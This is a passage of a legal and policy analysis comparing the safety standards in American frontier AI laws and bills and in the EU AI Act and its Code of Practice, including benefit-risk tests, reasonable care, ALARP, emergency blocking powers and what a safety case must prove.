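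Four non-profit groups take that last argument much further in a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". If they are right that no safeguard works, the only precaution left is to stop building frontier models, and the burden of that precaution is the models' entire value. British judges accepted a similar result for grindstones under an absolute duty, but a judge who weighs harm against usefulness would need strong evidence of the danger before doing the same.

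Florida brought more traditional claims when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state pleads negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance and deceptive practices. The case could therefore test the negligence formula more directly than California's, although it concerns a product already on sale rather than an escaped experiment.

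California's case has barely begun. Attorney General Bonta is still trying to get information from OpenAI, which he accuses of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. He set out his allegations in a newsletter on November 22 (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

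## What American frontier AI laws and bills require

No American frontier AI statute yet imposes an absolute duty to make a model safe. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Most of the bills before Congress would add outside assessment or give the government power to stop a dangerous model. Several use verbs such as "ensure" and "prevent", but usually qualify them with a test of reasonableness or a comparison of benefit and risk.

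### How California's SB 1047 grew milder

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version required developers to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it would have a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that kills many people. Developers that could exclude that possibility were exempt from most of the bill's duties. Other developers had to adopt safeguards and keep testing.

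Ruling out a capability is very hard. A tester can show that a model is able to design a dangerous pathogen by getting it to do so, but a month of failed attempts may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way, and later training could bring the ability out. Later drafts of the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which accountants use to mean a high level of confidence short of certainty. In August 2024 legislators softened the requirement again, to "reasonable care".

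Reasonable assurance depends on whether the model is safe, while reasonable care depends on how the developer acts. A developer might run every test that experts know of and still get unclear results. It would probably have taken reasonable care, but it could not give reasonable assurance that the model is safe. The final bill also kept a separate ban on releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer in this example could therefore have met its duty of care and still been barred from releasing the model.

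Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. He also objected to its stringent rules for basic functions, but agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted". The veto is therefore weak evidence that California would reject a duty of reasonable care in a bill with different coverage.

### State laws after the veto

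Legislators moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The think tank compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, all of which would require major developers to publish their safety protocols.

The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced this ban with duties close to California's. New York still requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but a developer that follows its framework no longer has to meet a separate test of how dangerous its model is.

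Illinois took a similar approach in SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed it, a framework with weak limits will pass.

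Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, uses a standard of due care, which is another name for reasonable care. SB 3444, also from Illinois, would shield developers from some liability.

A developer can also change the framework it has to follow. If its newest model exceeds a risk threshold in the framework, California law lets the developer raise the threshold, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification may embarrass the developer or draw objections from investors or journalists, but the Attorney General cannot reject the new threshold merely for accepting too much risk, because the statute doesn't set a maximum level of risk.

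### Testing without a pass mark

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers above a threshold of computing power to submit their models for testing by a new Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 29, 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

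The testing programme in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is meant to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight", not to make developers prove their models safe. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate also calls for a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The senators wanted to learn what the models could do before deciding how safe they had to be. In the meantime, a developer would comply by submitting its model for testing, even if the model did alarmingly badly.

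### The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefit and risk

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill, H.R. 9925, was proposed on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, defined catastrophic risk more broadly. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the $2 billion total could have counted. The July bill restored the single-incident rule, so these frauds would not count unless a court treated them as one event.

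The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a "large" developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an auditor each year to report whether it complied. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier decides whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and reports at least every six months.

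The bill defines these acceptable levels as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will produce $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

The model passes, and with the other figures unchanged it would pass at any chance of catastrophe below 20 percent. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the 1 percent chance. It would reduce the expected loss by $500 million, so both ALARP and Learned Hand's negligence formula would require it. The July definition would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A verifier could read the definition more cautiously and give extra weight to very large losses, but the text does not require that. The text also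 does not distinguish between the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk.

The test is also weaker because the bill makes it a benchmark for the verifier, not a direct command to the developer. The developer must hire the verifier, open its records and receive recommendations. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists no separate duty to achieve the acceptable level. However, the bill requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory and to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Officials could use these powers to create something close to a binding standard, or they could write rules that impose few constraints.

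The strictest duty in the July text falls on the verifiers. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. The verifier can keep its licence only by proving that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Careful testing alone is no defence. This is a duty of result, with the burden of proof on the verifier, although the result depends on a lenient comparison of benefits and risks. The duty would give verifiers a strong reason to be cautious, which might offset some of the pressure to please the developers that pay them.

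### Stopping a model in an emergency

The July bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can quickly issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. That order expires after 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

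The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach is a crime. A British prohibition notice also stops the activity before any appeal is decided, but it does not expire automatically.

The meaning of "imminent" determines how often the Secretary could use this power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or great damage. Under a literal reading, a model on sale that can help an amateur build a biological weapon creates a present risk, even if nobody is planning an attack. A judge might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and require harm to be close at hand, which could put the same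 model outside the Secretary's power.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

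That list of dangers is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. On Politico's description, a model that gave decisive help with a nerve agent would not trigger the power, because the list omits chemical weapons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The word "only" supports him, since a federal law that allows blocking only in narrow conditions may rule out blocking on other grounds. His comparison is less convincing on timing, because the July FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, though it defines the term loosely.

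An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had supported since June. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A narrow trigger protects companies from officials who would stop a model on thin evidence or for political reasons. But a trigger that makes officials wait until harm is close suits AI poorly. For example, no order can recall the copies of a model once a company has published it for anyone to download.

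### A duty of care in the Senate

In September 2026 Senate negotiators discussed a standard closer to negligence law. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would owe a "duty of care" and have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

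Although "preventing" is an absolute verb, here it describes only the goal of the design, so a developer that honestly designed for safety and failed would not automatically be in breach. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described the duty as taking "reasonable steps to prevent harm", which is ordinary reasonable care.

More unusually, senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking such steps. This would make reasonable care enforceable before anyone was hurt and require the developer to produce the evidence. It would reverse the burden of proof only if the developer lost when the evidence was evenly balanced.

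Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a separate framework in October. It sets out six principles for legislation and executive action but is not a bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Stronger bills in December

According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Of the three, the revised FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards and still relies on independent verifiers.

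The revised bill's largest known change is that it leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have prohibited states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and its summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would displace state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

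The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

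This is a duty to meet a standard that nobody has written yet. Officials could require developers to keep the chance of a catastrophe below a fixed number, adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard, or just pass a list of tests. The duty to comply might be strict in each case, as it is for a workshop owner whose regulator requires an interlock, but how much risk could remain would depend on what the officials wrote.

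A more specific part of the draft bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, make companies set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing the models. CAISI could also set levels of human oversight for companies to maintain. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Courts have tended to enforce checkable limits literally, and a numerical cap on computing power or on a test score would be checkable. "Meaningful" human oversight leaves more room for argument. Most of the bill's measures would not begin for 18 months, but the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

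Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. The bill requires a developer to obtain approval, based partly on the work of independent verifiers, before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator is unsure, the developer must wait, like the operator of a new British oil platform whose safety case has not been accepted. A licensing law can still be lenient, depending on the test for approval. A regulator that must approve any model whose benefits exceed its risks will approve many more models than one that must first be satisfied that the remaining risk is negligible.

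### Approval without a statute

The federal government already influences releases without such a law. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. Bullock writes that their statements and actions changed sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities.

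The June executive order set up only voluntary early access to models. The arrangement seems to have become firmer in practice, because Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

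Companies have good reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their products and could make trouble for them in other ways. But no statute sets a test for informal approval. Officials might require strong evidence from one developer and accept a few days of testing from another, and neither the public nor a rival could easily tell whether they had applied the same standard. Approval also gives a developer little legal protection, since a court hearing a later negligence claim could treat it as evidence of care but would not have to accept it as proof.

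### The standards side by side

| Law or bill | Standard | Who decides | Who proves or tests | Sanction or check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final text | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Developer, then a court | State | Civil penalties | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | No release at unreasonable risk | Developer, then a court | State | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced by amendment |
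| California SB 53 | Follow own framework | Developer | State | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Follow own framework | Developer | State | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Follow own framework | Developer | Outside auditor | Annual audits from 2028 | Effective 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit to testing; no pass mark | Energy Department | Energy Department | At least $1 million per day | In committee |
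| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefit-risk test | Licensed verifier | Verifier; Secretary for emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Since revised |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standard | Commerce Department for blocking | Independent verifiers | Government may block a model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Standards that the government will write | Commerce Department | Government evaluators | Civil penalties, blocked release, liability | Discussion draft |
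| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Commerce Department | Developer seeks approval; verifiers assess | No release without approval | Introduced December 2026 |
| Senate duty of care | Reasonable care | Commerce Department and courts | Developer, if asked for proof | Blocked release | Under discussion in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk, as a trigger for blocking | Commerce Department | Outside evaluators | Blocked release | Company revising it |

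### Where the wording comes close to an absolute duty

The words "ensure" and "prevent" do little by themselves to determine the legal standard, because a court would read the whole clause. In SB 1047, "prevent" followed the words "reasonable care". Under the July FRONTIER Act, safeguards must "ensure" only that benefits outweigh risks.

At least one proposal in Congress would impose an unqualified duty with a checkable result. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to "maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement. The wording resembles the duty to keep equipment in working order, which the Post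 Office was found to have breached when its postman's brake broke. If a shutdown mechanism failed when someone used it, a judge who followed that case would find a breach however carefully the developer had tested it. But the duty covers only one safeguard, so a developer with a working switch could comply while its model remained dangerous in every other respect.

The strictness of a ban on release depends on the condition a developer must meet, so a ban is not necessarily an absolute safety duty. The July FRONTIER Act prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The clause has no exception for a careful developer, but it requires only the statement and the fee. RAISE's original ban did limit danger, because it allowed release only if there was no unreasonable risk.

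A ban on unlicensed releases also differs in timing from a continuing duty to keep a model safe. Suppose a regulator approves a model under MONITOR, and a year later someone discovers a way to make it plan cyberattacks. The developer did not violate the ban, because the regulator had approved the model before its release. Under a continuing duty, the developer would be in breach from the moment the model was unsafe, whether or not anyone could have known.

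Some legislators would go further and ban the technology itself. In September Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On December 7 California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). A permanent ban is harsher than an absolute safety duty because a company cannot comply by making its product safe. It also avoids the question of how safe is safe enough. Courts would instead have to decide what counts as superintelligence or self-improvement, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue that their systems fell just outside the definition.

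### Whether any law or bill requires adequate safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claimed in August 2026 that no law or proposal required AI companies to have adequate safety practices. This was true of the frontier AI statutes, because they mainly require a developer to follow its own framework.

The claim was too broad as a statement about all law, because negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable precautions, even if courts usually enforce this only after an accident. It was also a little unfair to some proposals. Illinois SB 3261 included a duty of due care. The July FRONTIER Act required an outside judgement on whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate, and gave officials some power to make recommended fixes compulsory. ARI could fairly reply that a benefit-risk test is a poor measure of adequacy and that the Act did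 not directly require developers to pass it.

In September ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" written by the government. They also called for mandatory independent evaluations and for states to keep the right to add their own rules. They did not say how much risk the standards should allow.

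The SAFE AI Act would meet that request almost exactly, so ARI's claim about proposals is no longer true. MONITOR probably contradicts the claim too, if its regulator may refuse a licence because a developer's safeguards are inadequate. The revised FRONTIER Act does not go that far. Congress has passed none of these bills, and the SAFE AI Act would leave the hardest questions to officials, who would decide how safe a model must be and whether a developer may consider the cost of making it safer.

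## What European law requires of AI developers

European institutions argued about whether a company may consider cost when deciding on safeguards long before they regulated AI. The European Union's AI Act takes much of its safety wording from medical device law, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because a manufacturer can't omit a safeguard for being too expensive. It is less strict than an absolute duty, because a manufacturer that has done everything possible may still sell a device that carries some risk.

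### Medical devices and "as far as possible"

For years manufacturers took the phrase to mean much the same as ALARP. They relied on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which let them consider cost. They usually scored each risk by its probability and severity, and took no further action on risks with low scores. In 2010, three years after losing its case against Britain over workplace safety, the European Commission objected to this reading.

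The 2012 European edition of the standard therefore added annexes, called Annexes Z, explaining where it departed from European law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) write in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that manufacturers now had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, since it can nearly always add another alarm or another round of tests. Some consultants told their clients to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible, and "state of the art" seems to have meant something close to good industry practice. Most British employers also satisfy ALARP by following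 good practice, so the two standards probably differed less in daily use than in wording.

In 2017 a new Medical Devices Regulation kept the phrase but defined it, so that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, lowering the power of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, would cause fewer burns. But a unit too weak to cut has no benefit, so the manufacturer need not lower the power that far. If a sensor would prevent a few burns without affecting the cutting, but would add $2,000 to the price, the manufacturer has no obvious reason under this definition to leave it out, even if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

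A device's usefulness can depend on its price, because patients lose its benefits if safeguards make it so expensive that hospitals stop buying it. ISO accepts this point in its guidance but warns manufacturers not to use it to justify unnecessary risk. A manufacturer could still present an argument about price as an argument about patients, and a certifier would have to work out whether hospitals would really stop buying the device.

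### How Article 9 changed

Article 9 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit. A company that trains a general-purpose model comes under Article 9 only if it also supplies a high-risk system.

The Commission's 2021 proposal copied the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out that law's 2017 definition of the phrase. Fraser and Bello y Villarino could not find a reason for the omission, and inferred that the Commission wanted the phrase read narrowly, with no allowance for lost usefulness. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament both proposed less strict versions.

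| Text | Risks the developer must address | How far it must reduce them | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Known and foreseeable | "As far as possible" | Risk "judged acceptable" |
| Council, 2022 | Those most likely to occur that design or information can reasonably mitigate | "As far as possible" | Risk judged acceptable |
| Parliament, 2023 | Reasonably foreseeable | "As far as technically feasible" | Risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
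| Final Act, 2024 | Known or reasonably foreseeable, if design or information can reasonably mitigate them | "As far as technically feasible" | Risk "judged to be acceptable" |

The final text requires developers to reduce risk as far as is technically feasible, and it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Suppose an AI tool that sorts emergency patients still misses one heart attack in 20 after its developer has tried every known remedy. The developer has met the first requirement but may not sell the tool if that error rate is unacceptable. The second requirement works like a tolerability limit without a number. The Act does not say who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers certify most high-risk systems themselves, so they usually decide first, and a national regulator can challenge the result later.

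No court has decided whether cost counts. "Technically feasible" suggests that only engineering matters, much as the US Supreme Court read "feasible" in the Cotton Dust case. But Article 9 applies only to risks that a developer can "reasonably" mitigate, and it calls for an appropriate balance in carrying out the Act's requirements. A developer could argue that a ruinously expensive safeguard is not a reasonable way to mitigate a risk. A regulator could reply that "reasonably" only determines which risks the developer must address. The regulator's reading fits the text somewhat better, because legislators left "reasonably" out of the paragraph on acceptable risk, where Parliament had wanted it.

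### The dispute over ALARP

Fraser and Bello y Villarino published their paper just before the three institutions began negotiating the final text. They supported Parliament's draft and suggested ALARP as a compromise.

The paper's main objection to "as far as possible" is that industry decides what it means. If developers have to match the state of the art, they will look to the largest technology companies, whose view of how much risk reduction is enough can change for commercial reasons. The paper's example is Google, which in early 2023 planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept to keep up with OpenAI. Technical standards bodies are the other likely source of a definition, but their members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights.

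The paper also argues that the public has an interest in the cost of safeguards, because developers pass that cost on and the systems that could do the most good, such as tools for medical triage, are often among the riskiest. A developer applying ALARP has to explain why it did not reduce risk further, and the gross disproportion test still favours safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, which has many unlikely but very serious risks.

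They also make a serious case for keeping cost out of the legal standard. A developer has a commercial interest in settling every doubt in favour of the cheaper option, and it does so before the system is in use. Even judges find it hard to weigh social value against risk. A rule that ignores cost makes clear to companies that regulators will not accept price as an excuse. It also fits the European Union's precautionary principle, which favours caution where the science is uncertain.

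Another difficulty is that Article 9 protects fundamental rights as well as safety. Britain's HSE can estimate what people would pay for a slightly lower chance of dying. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm to a job applicant whom a biased system rejects because of her race, so it is unclear when the cost of preventing that harm would be grossly disproportionate.

The evidence that a strict rule makes companies hide their calculations is fairly weak because it rests largely on consultants' advice. Companies can also skew a calculation under ALARP, as the pipeline example showed. The advantage of ALARP is that a regulator can ask to see the figures, but this helps only if the regulator has staff who can check them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that regulators must guide these judgements and that affected people should have a say. Parliament's draft of Article 9 would have involved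 outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, but the final article omits this.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

A separate part of the Act covers frontier models. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk if they are just as capable or influential.

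Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not specify how far they must mitigate these risks, and it contains none of the usual qualifying words, such as "feasible", "reasonable" or "acceptable".

A voluntary code fills the gap. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and a developer that signs it agrees to this procedure:

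1. **Write a framework.** The developer defines risk tiers for each systemic risk and explains why using them keeps risk acceptable. Tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level.
2. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks that its model might pose.
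3. **Estimate each risk.** It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
4. **Add a safety margin.** The margin allows for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, for later improvements to the model, and for safeguards that users get around.
5. **Decide.** The developer may go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
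6. **Hold back if the answer is no.** It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
7. **Report.** Before release, it sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can complete more than 50 percent of a set of realistic hacking tasks. Its testers think a skilled attacker could score 15 points higher than they did, so the developer sets a 15-point margin and requires the safeguards for any model that scores above 35 percent. A model that scores 40 percent therefore needs them before release. A second developer sets its limit at 80 percent with a five-point margin, and releases an equally capable model with no extra safeguards.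 Both have followed the steps, although the second may have trouble justifying its limit.

The duty is strict in form. A developer may not use the expense of safeguards to justify releasing a model with an unacceptable risk, and the procedure does not require it to weigh the model's benefits against the danger. In this respect the Code is stricter than the benefit-risk test in the July FRONTIER Act. In practice, the duty is much less strict because the developer is free to define "acceptable".

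The Code can also require less than ALARP. If a third model scored only 10 percent and a cheap filter would halve the remaining risk, ALARP would require the filter. The Code already treats that risk as acceptable, so its acceptance test gives the developer no reason to add the filter. The Code's preamble partly closes this gap by noting that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. If other laboratories already use such filters, the AI Office could reasonably expect this developer to use one too.

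### Whether the AI Office can overrule a developer

The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can disagree. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act. The Office could therefore find that a developer completed every step in the Code and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk. A developer that has not signed the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

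A developer is legally presumed to have complied only if it follows a formal European standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament research service's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Office can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In effect, the Office has to make a case against the developer's judgement, and the Act sets no maximum level of risk that it could cite. Developers do not need permission before they release a model.

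Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, far above the $1 million per violation in California. But the Commission can fine only developers that acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that took proper care but misjudged a risk might therefore have to withdraw its model without being fined.

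The Office's capacity may limit it more than its legal powers do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the European Union had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

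### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). It postponed Article 9 but left Article 55 in place.

| Rule | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable with fines since 2 August 2026 |
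| Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary |
| New ban on certain sexual image generators | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| Article 9, sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | Not yet applicable |
| Article 9, regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet applicable |

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked those whose models pose systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

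Legislators postponed Article 9 partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without standards, developers had little official guidance on how far to reduce risk. Certifiers complained of the same problem with medical devices.

The omnibus did not change Article 9's test of acceptable risk. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay has a lasting effect, however, because a developer that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 9 until it changes the design significantly.

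The omnibus may also bring the medical device rule back into AI law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and allows it to limit Article 9 in those areas. For AI in medical devices, the Commission would have to compare Article 9's "as far as technically feasible" standard with the medical device rule, which requires risk reduction only up to the point where further safeguards would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

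The omnibus also adds to the Act's list of banned practices. Since 2 December, companies may not supply AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system designed to make such images is banned whatever its safeguards. A general image generator is banned only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without major technical changes, and the developer has not put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A developer has therefore not necessarily broken the ban if a new trick defeats its good safeguards, but it must correct the misuse once someone reports it.

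## What a frontier AI safety case must prove under each standard

The legal standard largely determines what conclusion a developer's evidence must support to justify releasing a model. Safety engineers call this conclusion the top claim of a safety case.

### Four top claims for one release

Suppose a developer wants to sell online access to a new model with extensive knowledge of biology. The developer worries most that someone will use the model to make a biological weapon that kills at least 1,000 people. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters conversations, and keeps the model on its own servers so that users cannot remove these protections.

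| Standard | Top claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute duty | Nobody can use the model to cause such an attack | Proof that covers every user, every request and every later change | One way of getting the help, however unlikely anyone is to find it |
| Tolerability limit plus ALARP | The chance of such an attack is below one in ten million a year, and any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth | An estimate of the chance and its margin of error; a list of further safeguards with their costs and effects | A credible estimate above the limit, or one affordable safeguard left out |
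| Reasonable care | The developer took the precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken | Records of tests, warnings and decisions; comparison with other laboratories and published guidance | An ignored warning, or an ordinary precaution skipped |
| Benefit-risk test | The model's expected benefits exceed its expected harm | Estimates of both that someone can compare | A much higher estimate of the harm, or proof that the benefits are exaggerated |

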